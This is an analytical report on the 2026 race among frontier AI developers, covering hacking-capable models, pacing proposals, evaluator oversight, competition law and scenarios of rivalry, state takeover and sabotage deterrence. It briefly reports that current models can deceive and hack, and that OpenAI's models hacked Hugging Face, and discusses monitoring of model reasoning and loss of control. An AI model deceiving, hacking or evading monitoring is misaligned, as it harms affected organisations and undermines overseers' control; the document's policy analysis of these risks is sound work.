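- On 14 April, in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company extended a programme for security specialists to thousands of people and introduced a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a post on his technology blog, called it apparently "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".
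- By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos had ever completed it.

But OpenAI had probably begun most of this work before the warning. Its programme for security specialists dated from February. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud Signal Major AI Capabilities Race*, a less reliable source than the others, reports that OpenAI had already completed the main stage of training for "Spud", later released as GPT-5.5. The article also describes a leak of Anthropic's internal documents that revealed Mythos, so OpenAI may have known about the model before the announcement.

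GPT-5.5 may also have become good at hacking without any special effort. According to The Decoder, the British testers think such skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a company building a better model would have matched Mythos eventually, whatever Anthropic said. GPT-5.4-Cyber is also weak evidence of a race, because OpenAI made it by adapting an existing model for vetted defenders, which is closer to the protective response Anthropic wanted than to a reckless one.

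The announcement also differs from the warning in Ding's model, as Ding acknowledges. Anthropic published test scores along with the evidence of danger and said Mythos scored higher than any other model on a variety of coding tasks. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, was among the partners with access and could try the model for itself. Even if the announcement made rivals hurry, they could have been reacting to the scores rather than the warning.

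Forceful warnings may also provoke political resistance. In June, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos, and it met much less political resistance than Anthropic had, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). A developer that noticed this might tone down its next warning. But Anthropic's tone in April may not have caused the resistance, because the Trump administration was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models.

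### A rumour about mathematics

The second illustration is much better evidence that news of a rival's progress can change what a developer does. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company then set its newest internal model to work on all the problems still open. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, a group that included about 10,000 agents working at once had proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down.

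A developer can evidently react to progress that nobody has made. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had heard rumours about Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The rumours were exaggerated, as the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, not the prize problem.

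Even here, the rumour was not the only cause. OpenAI said that a sudden improvement in its own model, which had been in training since 28 August, also inspired the effort. But according to Scientific American, Buckmaster says OpenAI seems to have already had a team on the problem, and that news of his work made it concentrate on a neglected version of the question. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says it was eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after hearing of the work. In both accounts, the rumour affected what OpenAI did, but it is unclear whether it started or redirected the project.

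More importantly, the rumour was about a mathematical result and contained no warning of danger. In Ding's model, proof of danger makes the rival more cautious, though news of progress may outweigh that caution. OpenAI had no such reason to hesitate over a mathematics problem. Anthropic hadn't chosen to announce the result either, so the episode isn't evidence about which developers stay silent. OpenAI also didn't necessarily speed up its research into more capable models. It mostly redirected a model it was already training to a new task, which is much easier than bringing forward a training run.

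Researchers would need to know what a rival was already planning to show that a safety warning had accelerated it. Ding proposes comparing the rival's actions with its earlier schedules for computing power and releases, and distinguishing faster capability research from wider access for defenders. An outside body would also need confidential records of developers' test results, including those that never led to a warning, to find out which dangers developers keep quiet about.

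## Can competing developers agree to slow down?

Several leading AI companies said in 2026 that the industry should slow down together. By early December they had agreed on audits and begun comparing measurements of their progress, but no agreement limited how fast any of them could develop AI. An effective agreement would need a limit that is hard to evade, a way to check compliance, a penalty for violations and a way to deal with developers who don't join. Competition law also makes an agreement to delay products much riskier than one to share safety information.

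### The proposals of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The company expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also promised to research how developers could check on one another, since nobody yet had a reliable way to do so.

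Support for a coordinated slowdown grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the petition's wording.

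On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
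2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, and on 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. OpenAI has not published a limit, so it is hard to hold the company to that statement.

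Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to create a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

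On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei called it "a start".

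In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed so that AI could not take over its own development entirely, and would pace progress at the frontier. He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which was noticeably less favorable than his company's language about pauses in June. Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits" on how far developers train their models until they can monitor them better.

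| | Who has to do anything | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | Nobody, until rivals also pause verifiably | Condition not met |
| "Pacing the Frontier" petition | Nobody | No international framework |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise | Evaluators have started work |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Its members, once it exists | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
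| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Signed, with no penalties or limit on speed |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody, unless they become law | Anthropic reports first voluntary steps |
| OpenAI's common limits | Nobody | A proposal, which Anthropic has answered |

### What one developer can achieve alone

A developer that slows down alone removes little more than its own share of the danger. Gan calculates the reduction using the model described earlier, in which three developers each spend half their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One developer then devotes a smaller share of its computing power to capability research, and the other two choose their best response.

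| Share chosen by the restrained developer | Rivals' share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one developer almost stops and achieves 27% of what the common rule would, mostly because its own models are no longer dangerous. If its rivals had carried on as before, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

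The rivals slow down a little because they have more to lose. With one competitor out of the race, each has about an even chance of winning the prize, up from a third, so a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable business. But each still wants to beat the other, so the monthly reduction in danger needed to persuade them to wait another month falls only from 8.25% to about 7.5%. If the prize were worth less than three times a developer's remaining business, the rivals would instead respond to a small cut by speeding up.

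A promise by all three would not hold in this model either, because each would gain by breaking it. At the 0.06% share, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of the danger, far less than a competing developer requires before it will wait.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it leaves every company free to choose its speed. Its audits could still make development safer. If they led every developer to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If developers also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

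However, the 54% figure shows how crude the model is. The model ignores what customers pay, so its developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Real companies need that income, so they would probably race less hard. They can also respond to one another over time, which may help them keep a promise.

### The case for going first

Amodei argues that a company changes its rivals' behavior by setting an example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few did, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

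This testimony comes from an interested party and concerns practices that a rival can easily copy. The events of the autumn fit it only partly. Six companies accepted outside auditors 17 days after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, but they had also just been through a series of security incidents, and the president wanted a deal. An auditor may also have much less access than an employee.

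A clearer case came in November, when OpenAI published how fast its models had been improving at the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this gave competitors a better view of the company's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer released his company's figures, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026). One company's disclosure can evidently prompt another's, though neither company slowed down.

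Slowing down also gives researchers more time to study the risks. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that slows down alone gets some of this benefit, and if it publishes what it learns, its rivals can use the results without slowing down themselves. Gan's comparison leaves this out. But the results must arrive before the rivals build the systems that need them, which is much less likely if only one company has slowed down.

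### What should the limit measure?

Developers could limit the computing power used to train a model, what the finished model can do, or the effort they put into making better models. Each limit is easy to evade in a different way.

Computing power is the easiest to count, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less of it. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every six months, then after a year developers could stay under a fixed cap while training a model that would previously have needed four times the cap.

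Pachocki therefore suggests a limit based on pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is its average surprise,

loss = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

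An agreed limit on pretraining loss could constrain developers soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below its current loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

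Companies can't yet compare their losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total surprise of 90 on the same passage. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second seems to have reached the danger zone. Measuring surprise per letter would fix this, as long as everyone used the same passages.

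Kaplan sees three deeper problems:

- **Loss misses later training.** Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, can add a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities.
- **Developers can shift the number.** It depends on the mix of training data and the format of the test.
- **A limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning,** which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

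*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the first problem with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, so it would pass every limit, however capable it was. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in method. They also worry about an "overhang" of discoveries that companies make but don't use while the limit lasts. If the limit ended or someone broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because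 it would gain time and give the industry a standard to improve.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, such as skill at hacking or AI research. But a test has to be harder than the model can manage, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are becoming too capable for the tests. A developer also learns the result only after training the model, so a limit based on the test can still stop the release of a model that exceeds it, but can't prevent the developer from creating one.

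The remaining option is to limit research effort, as Gan's common rule does. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of computing power would count. The simplest definition covers everything an AI company does, which leaves nothing to argue about but restricts safety research. Every exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their work as exempt. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that need little computing power. Ignoring those activities is reasonable for enforcement, but a good idea may need very little computing power to discover.

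| Limit on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Easy to count | Better algorithms get around it |
| Pretraining loss | Captures better algorithms as well as more computation | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Tested capability | Closest to the danger | Result comes after training, and tests wear out |
| Share of computing power for research | Slows progress before a dangerous model exists | Companies can relabel their work |

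Kaplan proposes using several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems right, because a company that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would stay within a limit on loss, but capability tests would detect its progress. However, companies would have more numbers to dispute, and someone would have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

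### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to assure rivals that a company is keeping to the limit, which public statements can't do. The evidence may contain secrets that would help those rivals catch up, but an evaluator can examine it and pass on only the conclusion. Amodei compares the role to that of bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside the bank's own staff.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The measure of computing power is the most useful for an agreement to slow down, since it would show whether a company had quietly moved its chips back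 into capability research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and which findings depended on the missing material. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

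So a rival would have to trust METR's judgement on an uncertain question without seeing the evidence. The rival might trust that judgement more readily if the same evaluators worked inside every company, or if each company could help choose the evaluators of the others. A clear limit would also help, because it is easier to determine whether a company has spent more than 10% of its computing power on capability research than how much AI has sped up its work.

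Evaluators inside known companies can't find a secret project elsewhere. In its June statement, Anthropic says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that verification can work, but says such systems took decades to build. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that a working pause would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The Project tried to set up a neutral body for tracing cyberattacks, and the paper argues from that experience that getting rival states to commit is the hard part, since people already know roughly what such a body would need to do.

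### What happens to a cheat?

Detection deters a company only if it leads to a penalty. In Gan's model, a developer that secretly gained three months on two equally advanced rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%, which is worth around 8% of everything it stands to gain. If evaluators had an even chance of catching the developer and it kept its head start either way, the penalty would have to be about 16% of its expected value to deter it. An industry club is unlikely to impose a fine that large.

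The accord sets no penalties, and the companies haven't said what powers the Standards Authority would have. The companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and it is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A purely private authority might be able to expel an AI company from its own membership, but that would hurt the company only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

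The other obvious response to a violation is for everyone else to speed up again. This needs no court and can make restraint self-enforcing under the conditions described earlier, but it is dangerous, particularly after a long slowdown in which unused discoveries have piled up. An agreement should therefore include smaller responses to use before everyone abandons the limit, such as more inspections or a temporary loss of access to chips. Anthropic's statement adds that the parties must agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

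### Developers who don't join

The accord covers most of the leading American developers but none of the Chinese ones. Outsiders limit how long the members can go slowly without losing their lead. If the members work at half speed and the outsiders at full speed, the members' lead shrinks by half a month every month. Chinese developers are about two to seven months behind on released models, so the lead would last about four to fourteen months.

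This is probably too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. Followers also have far less computing power. But companies that slow down while continuing to publish their methods would help outsiders catch up sooner.

Nvidia's signature is interesting because a chipmaker could make a limit harder to escape by refusing to sell chips to developers that reject it. However, the accord gives Nvidia no such role, and a joint refusal to supply those developers would raise legal problems of its own.

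### Competition law

Antitrust law treats rivals who share safety information very differently from rivals who agree to delay their products. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering justifications. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Gan notes that the Department of Justice applies this test to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting.

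The EU's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements that restrict competition and expressly mentions those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

Joint safety research, shared tests, incident reports and warnings about jailbreaks are therefore usually lawful in both the United States and Europe. The companies still have to avoid discussing prices, launch dates and product plans. The accord requires regular meetings between rivals, which make it easier to stray into those subjects.

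An agreement to hold back models is much riskier under competition law because customers would get less, or get it later. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement was illegal because it limited technical development, even though the companies hadn't fixed prices. AI developers would be slowing a dangerous technology rather than a remedy for pollution, which might help them win an exemption, but they would have to prove that consumers benefit.

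American law presents a similar obstacle. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Developers who told a court that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could respond that they still compete on price and quality, and that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But few company lawyers would want to be the first to test this defense.

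OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He gave airlines as an example of rivals that cooperate on safety. But Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". They can both be right, because Lehane's example fits shared tests and warnings but not an agreement to slow down, which would be like airlines agreeing to fly fewer planes.

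Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would ease lawyers' concerns about sharing safety warnings, but it would not authorise developers to agree to limit the speed of AI development. In September, Claims Journal said the chances of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of the year were slim.

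A company can always decide on its own to slow down, so each developer may be able to adopt Pachocki's proposed limit independently. But if companies privately promised one another to keep to the limit, a court could treat those promises as an agreement under antitrust law. The safest route is a law that imposes the limit on every developer, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

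*Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls it "pretty convenient" for a company to want its competitors to pause while billions of dollars in revenue keep coming in. Gan's model strengthens this suspicion. When all three developers follow the common rule, the computing power available for customers rises from 45% of the total to about 95%, so the companies could sell far more of their existing products and avoid most of their spending on the race.

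Others doubt the danger itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see the June warning as a business strategy, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl complaining that big AI companies were joining a "hype train". A company with a commercial motive can still be right about the risk, so the motive is mainly a reason to want evidence from people who don't share it.

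Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the kind of limit. Under a ceiling on capability, the leader must stop first and loses its lead as followers reach the same level. If every developer must instead advance at the same slow rate, their order stays the same. A cap on the share of computing power favours whoever has the most chips. OpenAI's loss limit is a ceiling, so it protects the leaders less than the critics might expect, unless it lasts so long that customers settle permanently with today's suppliers.

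Another worry is that start-ups can't easily pay for the auditors and board committee they would need to comply. Some bills apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them the burden. A threshold based on the models a company trains would match the risk better, since a small company with a very capable model may be as dangerous as a large one.

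### Would China go on?

Critics fear that an American slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. Amodei takes this seriously, and wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement on safety. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. A bigger lead lets American companies go slowly for longer, but controls meant to keep China behind also give its government less reason to trust an offer of joint restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* agrees with the company's warning but argues that it understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

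The objection is strongest against a long halt by American companies alone. It is weaker against delaying a particular model by a few months, which would preserve some of the lead. It also assumes that China would want to race regardless of the danger. Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls, though that gives them little reason to stop first.

The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about working with China on AI. In September it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, during a visit by President Xi Jinping, and encouraged further cooperation. But Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" that month, and by 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

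China's government has publicly favoured cooperation for longer. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and called for closer coordination of AI rules, but he didn't offer to slow Chinese developers down. The hotline doesn't commit either country to slowing down, but it could give the two governments practice at telling each other about accidents, which any later agreement would require.

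## How might a world with several advanced AI developers change over time?

A world with several advanced AI developers could change in at least five ways. One developer could pull away from the rest. Developers could merge, or states could take them over. Governments could limit the rivalry with common rules, or threaten and sabotage one another's projects. Competition could also gradually move decisions from people to AI systems, even if the number of developers never changed. One path can lead into another. For example, a developer that pulls away gives foreign governments a reason to act.

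### One developer pulls away

A small lead can grow if the leader uses its best model to build the next one and stops releasing models that rivals can copy. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. But it thinks a tiny group of people could still control the world's only army of superintelligences "for some months", assuming the systems are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. That could be long enough to make the advantage permanent if the leader can attack before anyone else has prepared a defence.

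*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the fear that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. A government with that fear might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the American project. A developer that gains a large lead could therefore provoke an attack, or a takeover by its own government, before it can use that lead.

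### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Developers could also end the race by joining forces. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance" that the project would succeed within two years.

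The clause is meant to let the leading developer finish its safety work without being overtaken. OpenAI cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The conditions leave OpenAI much freedom because it decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are to success. It also has to believe that it is behind, which is hard to establish when the strongest models are secret. If OpenAI and two rivals each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could reasonably say that neither rival was about to get there first.

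It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, doesn't mention it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he doesn't offer to step aside. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) described the omission as the end of the commitment. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause unchanged, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it.

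Either way, the clause is unreliable, because nothing enforces it and OpenAI would give up much more by stepping aside now than it would have in 2018, when it was a small non-profit. Altman also writes that he doesn't want a few companies to control superintelligence, which is an argument against any merger of leading developers.

A race between AI developers can continue after two of them merge. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from January 2026, two American companies are each a month behind the leader, OpenBrain, and merge to try to reach superintelligence first. OpenBrain then has one strong rival instead of two weaker ones, and no more time for safety work than before.

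### States take control

Governments can force developers to consolidate. Later in the January scenario, the United States learns that it has fallen behind China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to make OpenBrain sell most of its computers to the merged company, whose model seems more trustworthy. A committee of officials and company leaders then makes the important decisions. This ends the race among American developers, but the race with China continues between the two governments.

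A national project would also give foreign spies and saboteurs one obvious target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could protect itself, including its chip supply chain and staff.

Governments can influence the race between AI developers without taking over any of them. During its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, the Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. A government that buys a lot of AI can help one developer at another's expense. Anthropic nevertheless remained among the leading developers.

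### A rivalry under common rules

Rivalry can last if no developer can win outright and breaking the rules leaves developers worse off than keeping them. The most detailed proposal for such a world is "Plan A", the main story in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

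The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It is meant to work even if each side tries to cheat:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

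Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. All AI research is public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. As in Gan's proposal to publish everything, this openness makes a lead hard to keep and therefore less worth racing for.

AI Futures Project doesn't expect the deal to last forever. The hidden 1.5% of chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after six years those chips could do what all the world's chips could do at the start. The project thinks a secret programme would need more than a decade, but its plan also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Alexander adds that treaties break down; the nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, "barely made it two years". The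 plan is therefore to use the extra decade to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

Publishing all research could shorten that decade. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement worries that researchers will discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then not be enough.

The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario's deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten until China agrees. The critic doubts that governments would expose their economies to each other on such terms. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better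 than the status quo.

The critic also questions whether China would want the deal, since by the critic's estimate it is only about eight months behind in AI, and it leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else. The author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but points out that the United States would then have more reason to sign.

A purely American slowdown agreement would be easier to negotiate, but it already faces a legal challenge. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, citing the companies' public statements as evidence. The suit may well fail, but it gives company lawyers another reason to stop their companies from discussing the pace of development with rivals until a law allows it.

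### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states might restrain one another without any agreement. If a state rushing towards superintelligence loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop it in either case.

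They also have the means: they could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none should make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the major powers' situation.

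A threat deters only if carrying it out would make sense. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would bring disaster or domination, L the loss if it did, q the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C.

Suppose L is 100. A cyberattack that works half the time and has a downside of 5 is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%. Bombing works 90% of the time, but its downside is 45 because it might start a war, so it is worthwhile only once p exceeds 50%. The threat to bomb is therefore hard to believe until the danger is obvious, which may be too late.

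Detection is a serious weakness of deterrence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence needs clear red lines that other states can monitor, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. It also needs projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for foreign states to watch and sabotage them. A developer that improves its protection against theft, as Anthropic did in 2026, could make deterrence less stable by shutting out foreign spies.

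Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 foreign projects are real bids for dominance, and spies correctly flag nine of them. If the spies also wrongly flag 20% of the other 90, they raise 27 alarms, 18 of them false. Radar can detect incoming nuclear missiles, but the critic of *AI 2040* compares AI to a world where the only warning of a nuclear attack is a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

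Sabotage could also escalate. States have mostly sabotaged each other's projects during wars, and destroying a data centre would be a drastic step between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence through threats of sabotage would probably be temporary, since better chips and algorithms keep changing what a state would have to destroy. It accepts that deterrence could give safety researchers more time and that an unrestrained race also risks escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

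*AI 2040* tries to combine sabotage with a treaty. Under what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable, so that either can destroy the other's if the deal collapses. The inspections would make cheating easier to detect than under MAIM alone. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres invite seizure or a first strike. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can wait to see whether an alarm is real, because the submarines will survive an attack, whereas a country whose data centres are exposed may feel that it has to carry out its threat while it still can.

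The critic also argues that if China depended less on AI than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction of everyone's chips, even if nobody had broken the deal.

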